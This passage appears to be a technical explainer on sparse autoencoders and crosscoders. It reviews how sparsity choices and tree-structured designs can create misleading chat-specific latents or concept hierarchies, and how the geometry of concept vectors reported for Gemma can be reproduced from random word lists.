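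The angles between the split atoms are more informative. In the simple model above, the atoms for two breeds with a shared "dog" component are 60° apart, while those for two unrelated breeds are at right angles. An analyst can use this difference only if nothing else in training has changed the angles.

### Latents that seemed unique to a chat model

The penalty can also produce an apparent difference between two networks. Companies turn a base model, trained to continue text, into a chat model by training it further on conversations. A crosscoder, a variant of the SAE, compares the two models. Each latent has one strength, computed from both models' activations, and two atoms, one for reconstructing each model's activations. If the base model's atom shrinks to zero, the latent seems to represent something that chat training added.

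Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested this reading on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In the standard crosscoder the atoms can have any length, and the penalty on each latent is

strength × (length of the base atom + length of the chat atom)

They identified two ways in which this penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to the chat model.

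The first, *complete shrinkage*, happens when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. The threshold that set a weak activation to zero in the single-atom example can then shrink the base atom to zero while only shortening the chat atom. The part of the concept missing from the base model's reconstruction becomes reconstruction error.

In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two latents, one for each model. Suppose both atoms have length 1 and the strength is 1. The penalty for one shared latent is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The penalty for a chat-only latent and a base-only latent is 1 × (0 + 1) + 1 × (1 + 0), which is also 2. Because the penalties are equal, a concept that both models represent identically can look like one concept that chat training removed and another that it added. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only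 latents whose atoms had a cosine above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so some of them may reflect a real difference in when the models use a concept.

To detect both problems, they measured how much of each chat-only latent was present in the base model. They multiplied the latent's chat atom by the latent's strength on each input, found the scaling factor that best fitted the base activations, and divided it by the corresponding factor for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. For example, if the concept is present in the chat model every time the latent fires, and in the base model at the same strength on 80% of those occasions, the ratio is 0.8.

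Fitting the factor to different parts of the base activation separates the two causes. The *error ratio* comes from fitting it to what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and a high value indicates complete shrinkage. The *reconstruction ratio* comes from fitting it to what the other latents reconstructed, and a high value indicates latent decoupling. Minder and colleagues counted a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. Most of the chat-only latents in the standard crosscoder missed at least one of these thresholds.

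They then trained a crosscoder with a BatchTopK rule, which keeps the highest-scoring latents across a batch of inputs so that an average of k remain active per input. This rule puts no direct penalty on the length of an atom, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. It also counts active latents, so a shared concept represented by two latents counts twice. The table gives the number of latents that each crosscoder marked as exclusive to the further-trained model, and the share of these counted as false because their ratio is above 0.6.

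| Further-trained model | Exclusive latents, L1 | False | Exclusive latents, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

To rule out the possibility that the BatchTopK crosscoder had simply marked fewer latents, Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 latents in each Gemma crosscoder that were most specific to the chat model by atom length. Both ratios were below 0.2 for 301 of the BatchTopK latents but only 13 of the L1 latents.

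An intervention led to the same conclusion. It added the chat-side contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. In both crosscoders, adding every latent closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured in a response. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the selected latents whose atom lengths most favoured the chat model closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half that most favoured the chat model did no better than the other. The two crosscoders had captured about the same information, but atom length showed which latents mattered to the chat model's behaviour only in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

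The BatchTopK rule also has a bias, which favors shared latents. It ranks a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model above an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model, so the count of 134 may be too low. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias, they found more chat-only latents, but decoupling also rose, and the number of latents that passed both tests did not. Neither crosscoder can distinguish a concept that chat training created from an existing one that now activates in new contexts.

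### Setting L0 too low

With BatchTopK, the experimenter sets L0, the average number of active latents per input, instead of a penalty weight. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that the choice of L0 changes which directions the SAE learns. Researchers usually treat it only as a trade-off in which fewer active latents mean somewhat worse reconstruction.

One experiment used artificial activations built from five features at right angles. Each feature was present on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were present at a time, giving a true L0 of 2. The fifth feature tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. Another SAE was started at this correct solution and trained with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from the solution, and its atoms for the first four features each gained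 a component of the fifth. When the data was changed so that the fifth feature tended to be absent if the others were present, those atoms gained a negative component of it instead.

Suppose the latent for feature 1 fires, sparsity leaves no room for another latent to represent feature 2, and feature 2 is present at strength 1 on 60% of such inputs. An atom for feature 1 alone leaves an average squared error of 0.6. If the atom also includes feature 2 at strength 0.6, the squared error is 0.4² on 60% of inputs and 0.6² on the other 40%, which averages 0.24. The mixed atom reconstructs the inputs better, even though it no longer represents a single feature.

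The effect was large in a test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0 had 4.88. Choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore mean rejecting the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is below its true value. Too high an L0 also mixed features but left many latents correct, whereas too low an L0 affected all of them. Lowering L0 to 11 during training corrected an SAE that began with too high a value, but raising it did not fully correct one that began too low.

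The angles between atoms therefore partly reflect which features occur together in the training text. Two concepts that often appear in the same sentence can end up with similar atoms even if the network represents them at right angles. This could confound the comparison of dog breeds, where the angle was the remaining evidence of a shared parent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a check based on these angles. They train SAEs at a range of L0 values and calculate the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms. Mixing makes atoms more alike, and in the artificial data the average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers limited to a few latents also performed best at an L0 of around 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

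The curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the check to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low rather than to find the exact optimum. The check also works best if the network's own features are close to orthogonal. If related concepts have similar directions, the L0 with the least overlap between atoms may not be the correct one, so the agreement with the classifiers is important.

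The crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B had an L0 of about 100. The right L0 for a crosscoder may differ from that for an SAE, but if it is also near 200, even the latents that passed both of Minder and colleagues' tests may mix concepts that tend to occur together in chat.

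## Checking a hierarchy reported by a tree-structured method

A standard SAE tends to break up nested features, so several research groups have designed dictionaries that favour nesting. These can recover hierarchies that a standard SAE would miss, but a dictionary built to contain a tree will contain one whether or not the network does. Judging such a tree requires separating the properties the method guarantees from those that could have turned out differently.

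### How each method builds in a tree

The oldest approach changes only the penalty. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, start from a tree drawn before training, with an atom at each node. They want the code for an input to use an atom only if it also uses all of that atom's ancestors. To encourage this, they group each atom with its descendants and penalise every group. For one parent and one child, the version they used on image patches is

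penalty = max(|parent strength|, |child strength|) + |child strength|

Using the child alone at strength 1 gives a penalty of 2. Adding the parent at any strength up to 1 doesn't increase the penalty, so a parent can be active without adding to the penalty whenever its child is active.

This reverses the earlier result for dogs and labradors, where p was the "dog" direction and c was what the network adds for "labrador". With p as parent and c as child, the penalty for a labrador is now 1 + 1 = 2. With the absorbed atom (p + c)/√2 as the child, it is 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83. The penalty for an ordinary dog is 1 in both cases, so the total penalty is lower with the network's own features.

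The same penalty can also produce a tree from features that do not form one. Suppose two features lie at right angles, never occur together, and are equally common, each with strength 1. If one is the parent atom and the other the child, the penalty is 1 for inputs with the parent feature and 2 for inputs with the child feature, an average of 1.5. Suppose instead that the parent atom points halfway between the two features and the child atom points along their difference. Every input then uses both atoms at strength 0.71, and the child's sign shows which feature is present. The penalty is 1.41 for every input. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, so the second has the lower loss for any positive λ. An analyst would see a general parent and a child that refines it, although neither feature is a kind of the other. An L1 penalty would favour the original features, because it is 1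 for them and 1.41 for the second dictionary.

A tree with two separate roots would avoid this error, but the experimenter must choose the shape in advance. Jenatton and colleagues tried 21 shapes on image patches and note that dictionary learning alone provides no way to select one. They see the penalty's influence as an advantage, since the atoms will "*self-organize* to match the prior". When they learned a tree of 13 topics from 1,714 machine-learning papers, very common words such as "the" and "of" collected at the root. The penalty should produce this result, because the root takes part in almost every document.

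Their comparison with flat dictionaries of the same size is more informative. They removed 90% of the pixels from image patches and used each dictionary to fill them in. The mean squared error, multiplied by 100, was 65.9 with a tree and 72.1 without. With half the pixels missing, it was 18.6 with a tree and 19.3 without. The tree could have made the reconstruction worse, so this result does depend on the images. It shows that a tree is a useful assumption for image patches, though a different structure might have helped as much.

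A Matryoshka SAE has no explicit tree. As Costa, Fel and colleagues explain in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), it divides the dictionary into nested portions and adds up their reconstruction errors:

loss = sum over portions of ‖x − reconstruction from that portion alone‖²

The earliest latents belong to every portion, so training makes them learn directions that reduce the error on many inputs. This also discourages absorption. Suppose the first portion contains only the "dog" latent. For a labrador, the first portion leaves a squared error of 2 if that latent is off and 1 if it is on. The extra error is larger than the reduction in L1 penalty from absorption unless λ is above about 1.7. The loss therefore makes early latents general and later ones specific, but it does not link a later latent to any particular early one.

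*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces H-SAE, which does specify the parent-child pairs. H-SAE attaches a small SAE to every latent of an ordinary TopK SAE. The small SAE runs only when its parent latent is active and keeps only its highest-scoring child. If the parent is "dog", the child is meant to supply whatever distinguishes a corgi from dogs in general. Every parent has the same number of children, 16 or 64 in the paper's experiments, whether it represents dogs or days of the week.

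Costa and colleagues' own design, MP-SAE, changes the encoder. It uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects atoms one at a time:

1. Compare the activation with every atom and select the one with the highest score.
2. Subtract that atom's contribution.
3. Repeat with whatever remains.

After each subtraction, the remainder is at right angles to the atom just selected, so atoms selected together tend to overlap little. Costa and colleagues found that these atoms overlapped less than in standard SAEs, even though the dictionary as a whole had more overlap. The subtraction step makes low overlap likely, so this result is weak evidence that the network itself separates the levels of a hierarchy in this way.

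MP-SAE does not require a general atom to fire whenever a specific one does. If a dictionary contains both the "dog" atom p and (p + c)/√2, a labrador represented as p + c scores 1 on the first and 1.41 on the second. The encoder selects the second, which leaves no residual, so the "dog" latent stays off.

*Tree SAE* assigns each latent a parent, which is either a latent in an earlier layer or an imaginary root. A gating rule sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is off. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each layer, much as in a Matryoshka SAE.

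Training also moves children between parents. A parent's "capacity" is the total loss on the inputs where it fires. The algorithm gives the next child to whichever parent would then have the most capacity per child. With capacities of 12, 5 and 3 and four children to place, three go to the first parent, one to the second and none to the third. The actual tree only approximates this allocation, because a child moves only if it has been inactive for more than 10 million tokens. Even so, a parent may have many children because it fires often or reconstructs badly, and the number of children does not measure how many subtypes the network distinguishes.

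| Method | What the design guarantees or favours | What depends on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Tree penalty | The tree's shape, parents active with their children, general atoms near the root | Whether a tree works better than a flat dictionary of the same size |
| Matryoshka SAE | General latents early, specific ones later | Which later latents fire with which early ones |
| H-SAE | Two levels, equal numbers of children, children that fire only with their parent and one at a time | Whether a child is a coherent special case of its parent |
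| MP-SAE | Little overlap between atoms selected together | Whether specific atoms fire alongside general ones |
| Tree SAE | Children that fire only with their parent, more children where the loss is high | Whether parent and child have related meanings, although the loss favours this too |

An analyst can disregard anything in the middle column when deciding whether the network has a hierarchy.

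### Why activation coverage misleads

Standard, Matryoshka and MP-SAE dictionaries do not specify the parent of each latent, so researchers look for parent-child pairs after training. They usually rely on activation coverage, accepting a pair if the parent is active on, for example, 90% of the child's firings.

Coverage can be high by chance. If two latents fire independently, the expected coverage is the parent's firing rate, so a parent that fires on 20% of inputs will on average cover 20% of any unrelated child's firings. The chance that it covers all the firings of a child that fires n times is 0.2ⁿ. For a child that fires three times, this is 0.008, so a million such pairs would produce 8,000 false edges on average. A dictionary of 24,576 latents has about 600 million ordered pairs in total.

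| Parent's firing rate | Child fires 3 times | Child fires 10 times | Child fires 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 20% | 8,000 | 0.1 | under 0.001 |
| 50% | 125,000 | 977 | 1 |

The table gives the expected number of fully covered pairs per million when all the latents are independent. Requiring a minimum number of firings removes most of these false edges, but loosening the coverage threshold restores some of them. If a child fires on 20 inputs and the parent has to fire on at least 18 of them, a parent that fires on half of all inputs passes about 200 times in a million, and one that fires on 80% of inputs passes about one time in five.

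More data will not remove every false edge, because latents that are not hierarchically related are often still correlated. For example, two latents may both fire mainly in legal documents without either being a special case of the other. An analyst should at least compare a pair's coverage with the parent's overall firing rate, and preferably with the parent's firing rate in similar text.

*Tree SAE* describes two such failures in its own dictionaries, trained on GPT-2 small. One involves a latent that fires on about 20% of tokens and has no recognisable meaning. The paper calls it a "PCA feature" because its atom lies close to the first principal component of the activations. Most of the rarer, interpretable latents had perfect coverage with it, which would make it the parent of many unrelated concepts. The paper attributes this to how often the latent fires. But a 20% firing rate would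 give an unrelated child a coverage of only about 20%, so frequency cannot fully explain the result for children that fire often. The gating rule may contribute, since it guarantees perfect coverage for any children assigned to that latent.

The other failure involves a latent for times, which fires on words such as "today" and "morning". Coverage assigned it three children. Two were more specific time latents, including one for "Monday", but the third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was only weakly active on those words. Coverage counts any activation above zero as a firing, so this weak activity counted as much as a strong response to "morning".

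### The reconstruction condition

To exclude such pairs, *Tree SAE* adds a reconstruction condition, which requires both atoms to help rebuild the child's concept. If d is a vector of length one in the direction of that concept, the score is

score = the smaller of (d · parent atom) and (d · child atom)

The concept for a labrador is p + c, so d is (p + c)/√2, and the atoms p and c both score 0.71. A parent at right angles to the concept scores 0.

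The direction d is unknown in a real network, so the researchers estimate it with a probe, a linear classifier trained to distinguish the tokens on which the child fires from all others. Checking against the probes worked as intended in both failure cases. The PCA feature aligned poorly with the probes for its ten best-covered children, and the time latent aligned well with the probes for its time-related children but not with the one for its political child.

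The probe could also reject a true parent. If c is present only in labradors, a classifier can identify them from c alone. It could then ignore p, and "dog" would fail the test as a parent of "labrador". When activations are noisy, using p as well helps the probe classify. The score therefore depends partly on noise, and a low score does not rule out a hierarchy.

The condition is also not enough on its own. A latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe for "Monday" better than the time latent did, so the researchers require both coverage and alignment.

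The main comparison used 100 parents sampled from the more active half of each dictionary. A parent-child pair passed if both atoms were among the five that best matched the child's probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more passing pairs than TopK, Matryoshka or MP-SAE dictionaries, whether the pairs came from the Tree SAE's own tree or from a search based on coverage.

The difficulty is that Tree SAE's loss trains it towards this score. The paper derives approximate losses for a single child concept, where P and C are the cosines of the parent and child atoms with that concept. Leaving out the small overlap between the atoms, they are

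standard loss ≈ 1 − P² − C²

layered loss ≈ 2 − 2P² − C²

If the child atom matches the concept perfectly and the parent is unrelated to it, the standard loss is 0 and the layered loss is 1. If both atoms have a cosine of 0.71 with the concept, the standard loss is still 0 but the layered loss falls to 0.5. Only the layered loss therefore pushes the parent toward the child's concept.

The paper presents this as proof that the design enforces the condition. The derivation does not depend on the network having a more general concept for the parent to represent. If training assigned unrelated children to the same parent, the loss would still pull the parent's atom towards all of them. A Tree SAE's high score is therefore partly a sign that training lowered the loss, and its lead over the other designs is weaker evidence about GPT-2 than it seems.

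The results for ordinary TopK SAEs avoid this problem because their loss has no layers. In those dictionaries, pairs with higher coverage tended to match the probes better at every sparsity level tested. This supports using the reconstruction condition to screen pairs, but it doesn't support the ranking of the methods.

### An independent set of tests

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested several SAE designs against seven requirements drawn from research on taxonomies and SAEs. They scored each requirement without human labels, and none of the designs had been trained to meet all seven together.

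| Requirement | Score | Value expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent represents a coherent concept | Average similarity of the images on which it fires, weighted by strength | Similarity of two random images |
| Parents are more abstract than children | Share of pairs in which the parent's images are less alike than the child's | 0.5 |
| Siblings are related | Average similarity between the siblings' most typical images | Similarity between random latents |
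| A child implies its parent | Activation coverage | The parent's firing rate |
| Parents are at least as strong as children | Share of joint firings on which the parent is as strong or stronger | 0.5 |
| Parents usually appear in a specific form | Share of the parent's firings on which at least one child fires | Depends on how many children there are and how often they fire |
| Strengths rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child, when a child is active | 0 |

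The abstractness score is based on the assumption that a specific latent responds to similar images and an abstract one to varied images. Grandien and colleagues checked this on the class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The score was 0.94, so it detects a hierarchy that people have already defined.

They compared six SAE types: a standard TopK SAE, H-SAE, MP-SAE, two Matryoshka designs and EWG-SAE. One Matryoshka design nests portions of the dictionary, as described above. The other nests sparsity levels, reconstructing each activation from its 64 strongest latents, then from 128, and so on up to the full dictionary. EWG-SAE divides the latents into separate groups with different sparsity weights.

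All six had about 6,144 latents and were trained on three encoders' representations of captioned web photographs. The encoders were CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and the multimodal model Gemma-4 E2B, whose activations were taken at image patches. Each training run was repeated with three seeds.

H-SAE supplies its own tree. For the other five, Grandien and colleagues drew an edge wherever coverage, weighted by the child's strength, reached 0.9. They discarded latents that fired on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, removed very small groups and latents with too many children, and deleted edges that skipped a generation. They then computed the scores on separate images. The graphs for CLIP had the following sizes, with standard deviations across seeds.

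| SAE type | Latents in the graph | Parents | Children per parent | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 ± 42 | 225 ± 16 | 13.4 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 ± 57 | 168 ± 10 | 15.8 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary | 1,012 ± 99 | 99 ± 2 | 17.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 ± 19 | 1,372 ± 14 | 4.5 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 ± 0 | 361 ± 0 | 16.0 | 0 |
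| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

H-SAE has the largest and most regular hierarchy in the table, but every number in its row was fixed before training, so it would have had 361 parents with exactly 16 children each on any data. Its good scores on coverage and on how often a parent appeared with a child also follow from the design.

The method did badly on the scores that were not guaranteed in advance. Its latents scored close to random images on coherence, and its abstractness score was near 0, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Taken literally, that score means that children were more abstract than their parents, but Grandien and colleagues attribute it to children that had no coherent meaning. For instance, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the images that most activated one of those children had nothing obvious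 in common.

The standard TopK SAE provides better evidence of a hierarchy than H-SAE does, because a method biased against a structure has a low false-positive rate for it. Nothing in the TopK SAE's design favours nesting, and its sparsity constraint tends to discourage it, yet about a third of its latents entered the graph. The pairs also scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity.

The coverage rule selects parents that fire more often than their children, and latents that fire often tend to respond to more varied images. Part of the abstractness score may therefore come from how the graph was built, and a baseline of 0.5 is too easy to beat. This effect cannot explain the whole score, because the Matryoshka SAE with a nested dictionary scored only around chance on a graph built the same way. Grandien and colleagues also give chance values for the scores but not for the graph,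 so it is unclear how many edges would remain if the latents fired independently.

The deepest hierarchy came from the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity. One of its branches led from birds to chickens and then to roosters, hens and eggs. The first two levels clearly differed in abstractness, but the differences below them were small. About 1,700 of the SAE's latents fired together with a sibling on more than half of the inputs where either fired, so some of the apparent depth may consist of near-duplicates.

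MP-SAE had the best reconstruction of the six on CLIP, but its graph was empty. This is not evidence that CLIP lacks a hierarchy, because coverage requires parents and children to fire together and MP-SAE's encoder discourages similar atoms from doing that. When Grandien and colleagues instead built a graph from the similarity of the latents' activations, it included 504 latents, but coverage was only 0.12 and the abstractness score was 0.03. On Gemma-4, the original procedure found a single parent with its children in two of the three training runs and nothing in the third.

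Graph statistics were stable across seeds on CLIP, where the number of TopK latents in the graph varied by about 2%, compared with 17% on Gemma-4. Such stability shows that the graph's size is not peculiar to one training run. But graphs with the same number of edges can have different edges, and a method that imposed its structure would also produce similar counts every time, as H-SAE does.

The differences between SAE types were much the same for all three encoders, although the graphs for DINOv2 were smaller. Grandien and colleagues conclude that SAE training, more than the encoder, causes the difficulties in learning hierarchies. So someone who knew only a tree's depth or regularity could guess the SAE type more easily than the encoder.

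A tree's content can still reflect the encoder. In one CLIP hierarchy, a latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Swimming pools and billiards look nothing alike, but captions use the word "pool" for both. Nothing in the SAE's design favours that grouping, so it is probably a real property of CLIP, even though it would be a poor way to classify things in the world.

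### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues also found soft absorption, in which the parent stays on but weakens as the child gets stronger. Coverage cannot detect this because it doesn't measure strength.

The dog example shows how it can arise. Suppose a dog resembles a labrador to a degree s between 0 and 1, so that its activation is p + sc. A dictionary with the atoms p and (p + c)/√2 reproduces this exactly with

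"dog" strength = 1 − s

"labrador" strength = 1.41s

As s rises, the "dog" latent falls from 1 to 0, although the network still represents "dog" at full strength. Coverage remains perfect until s reaches 1. The latents' total strength is 1 + 0.41s, compared with 1 + s for the network's own features, so an L1 penalty favours the misleading version.

For an auditor, this means a general latent can be weakest on the clearest examples. An alarm that sounded when the "dog" latent exceeded 0.6 would miss every dog with s above 0.4. If a "deception" latent behaved the same way, an alarm based on it could miss the most typical cases of a particular kind of deception.

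In every SAE type with a graph, parent and child strengths were positively correlated on average, but negatively correlated for many parents. The Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption but did not eliminate soft absorption. H-SAE's gating did not prevent soft absorption either, because gating requires only that the parent be active. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent strengths might be more useful than a sparser one without them.

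A child can be stronger than its parent without this being an error. For example, a model may be more certain that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. The researchers therefore assess strengths across many images instead of requiring the parent to be stronger in each one.

### Results on language models

Grandien and colleagues tested only images, and the designers of hierarchical SAEs report better results on language models. But those results mostly concern reconstruction and absorption, and not all of the designs keep the advantages they have on artificial data.

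MP-SAE is the clearest example. Costa and colleagues built artificial activations from 20 concepts, three of which had three children each, and varied how similar the siblings were. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. The Matryoshka SAE sometimes avoided this but made siblings' atoms point away from one another. MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the sibling similarities when the similarities were low or moderate. At the highest similarity, 0.9, it still separated the levels but got the sibling similarities wrong, as expected from its bias toward separate levels. All of these data sets contained a tree, so the test did not measure MP-SAE's false-positive rate.

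On GPT-2 small, *Tree SAE* reports that MP-SAE had more absorption and splitting than even a standard TopK SAE. Its latents were also the least interpretable, although its reconstruction was the best. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs both had much less absorption and splitting than TopK, with little difference between them. At this dictionary size, the explicit tree therefore had no clear advantage on these measures over nesting the dictionary, but Tree SAEs did better in smaller dictionaries.

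Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion Gemma 2-2B activations from Wikipedia articles in many languages. Compared with TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level latents, the H-SAEs reconstructed activations better, had less absorption, and had fewer separate latents for the same thing in different languages. To measure this duplication across languages, Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. On a scale from 0 (identical sets) to 16 (no overlap), the English and French sets differed by an average of 8.4 for the H-SAE and 9.8 for the standard SAE.

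These results don't establish that Gemma has the hierarchy that H-SAE displays. Adding 16 or 64 children to every latent gives the dictionary more capacity, which should improve reconstruction whether or not the children are real subtypes. The absorption and translation results show that the top-level latents are more useful, but a child could be meaningless without affecting either result.

The evidence for the hierarchy itself consists of examples. A latent for marriage had children for divorce, engagement and marriage, and one for question words had children for "what", "where" and "who". These children are much more convincing than those Grandien and colleagues found in images, but Muchane and colleagues showed only cases where the child was strongly active.

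The two H-SAEs also differed in their number of parents, which could affect how coherent the children look. Both activated 32 parents per input, but Grandien and colleagues' version had only 361 in total, so each fired on about 9% of inputs on average. In a version with 16,000 parents, like Muchane and colleagues' larger one, the average is 0.2%. A parent that fires so rarely can have a narrow topic, and its children share that topic because they can fire only when the parent does. If a parent fires on passages about marriage, even an arbitrary subset of those passages will be about marriage.

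An analyst could check for this by showing readers the set of passages on which a child fires, mixed in with equally large sets drawn at random from the other passages on which the parent fires. If readers see a distinct subtype in the random sets about as often as in the child's set, the gating is enough to explain why the parent and child look like a hierarchy.

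## Checking claims that concepts are orthogonal or form polytopes

An analyst can also look for a hierarchy without training a dictionary, by computing a vector for each concept and measuring the angles between the vectors. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, did this with the vectors that a language model assigns to the tokens it can output. They concluded that the vector for a general concept is at right angles to the differences between the vectors for its special cases, and that a set of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. The H-SAE design builds on this geometry. Critics soon obtained the same pictures from lists of random words, and the dispute that followed showed which parts of the result come from the method and which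 come from the model.

### Angles depend on the inner product

In the last step of a language model, each token y has a fixed vector γ(y), called its unembedding. The model compares it with the final activation λ:

P(y) is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y))

Only dot products between an activation and a token vector affect the output. Multiplying every token vector by an invertible matrix, and applying the compensating change to every activation, therefore leaves every prediction the same but can change the angles between token vectors. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but doubling the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are about 53° apart.

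A claim that two concepts are orthogonal therefore needs a choice of inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. Park and colleagues want concepts to be orthogonal if one can vary without the other, like the language of a word and whether it refers to a man or a woman. They call an inner product with this property a causal inner product. To estimate it they use whitening, a linear rescaling after which the token vectors vary equally in all directions and without correlation:

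g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) × (γ(y) − average γ)

They then define a vector for a concept such as "animal" from the set of all animal tokens. Adding this vector to the final activation should make animal tokens more likely without changing the relative odds among them. If it also favoured mammals over birds, it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". Every animal token must therefore have the same dot product, b, with a vector of length one in the concept's direction. Park and colleagues choose the origin so that all other tokens have a dot product of zero, and they give the concept vector the length b.

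Their main theorem is that, if such vectors exist,

parent · (child − parent) = 0

The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a difference vector that separates mammals from other animals. Adding the "animal" vector must not change that contrast, so the difference vector is perpendicular to the "animal" vector under the causal inner product. By similar reasoning, the "animal" vector is perpendicular to the difference between "bird" and "mammal", and each step down a chain such as organism, animal, mammal is perpendicular to the step before.

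### The tests on Gemma

The theorem applies only if a model has such vectors, so Park and colleagues looked for them in Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens in a space of 2,048 dimensions. They took their concepts from WordNet, a database that places each sense of a word under more general ones. The word "dog", for example, counts as an example of "mammal" and of every concept above it. They kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that cover at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each concept vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the concept's words lie far from zero but close to one another.

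They first estimated each vector from 70% of the concept's words and projected the other 30% onto it. The theory predicts scaled projections of 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for the rest. The held-out words came out near 1 and random words near 0.

Next they measured the cosine between each parent vector and the matching child-minus-parent difference. It was close to 0, as predicted, but far from 0 when they replaced the parent with a randomly chosen concept. It was also far from 0 for true parents without whitening, so the result depends on whitening and does not hold under the ordinary inner product. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

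They also added concept vectors to the final activation. Moving from "plant" towards "animal" changed the log-odds between plant and animal tokens by 5.13 on average, and the log-odds between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. For any text, the change in log-odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two token vectors, so this experiment measures the same geometry again and is not a separate test of the model's behaviour.

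### The same pictures from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reran the original code on other word lists, including five meaningless categories of about 100 objects each. The first category began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". In the plots, these categories showed the same right angles as the animal categories and formed the same kind of polytope. The animal categories still showed both patterns when the researchers replaced Gemma's token vectors with random ones, a control similar to running an SAE on an untrained network.

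In a second set, made up of emotions, words for joy came out roughly perpendicular to words for sadness, although Golechha and colleagues expected opposites to point in opposite directions. This is weaker evidence than the nonsense categories, because it is debatable whether joy and sadness should be opposites in a space built from next-word predictions. Some sentences make both "joy" and "sadness" more likely as the next word.

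Park and colleagues define the polytope of a set of concepts as the convex hull of their vectors, which any set of vectors has. Three vectors form a triangle unless they lie on a single line. In 2,048 dimensions, a randomly chosen vector almost never falls inside the shape that the others form, so finding each concept at its own corner is not evidence that the concepts are separate categories.

The gathering of words around the corners of the plots is less informative than it seems, because Park and colleagues estimated the vectors from the same words that they plotted. With their estimator, the average projection of those words onto the concept vector is exactly 1 on the scale above, whatever the words are. A commenter on the forum version of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* similarly argued that the mammal words in the plot of animals and mammals had also helped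 to determine the animal direction, so they would land in the expected part of the plot anyway.

### Why any nested word lists pass

The right angles have a similar explanation. Suppose that all token vectors have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and that a concept's vector is the mean of its tokens' vectors. Let the parent list have P tokens, of which C make up the child list. Each token on both lists contributes 1/(P × C) to the dot product of the two means, so

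parent mean · child mean = C / (P × C) = 1/P

parent mean · parent mean = P / P² = 1/P

The two are equal, so parent · (child − parent) is exactly 0. The proof uses only the fact that one list contains the other.

Suppose the parent list has three tokens and the child is the first of them. The parent mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the child is (1, 0, 0). The child minus the parent mean is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and its dot product with the parent mean is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0.

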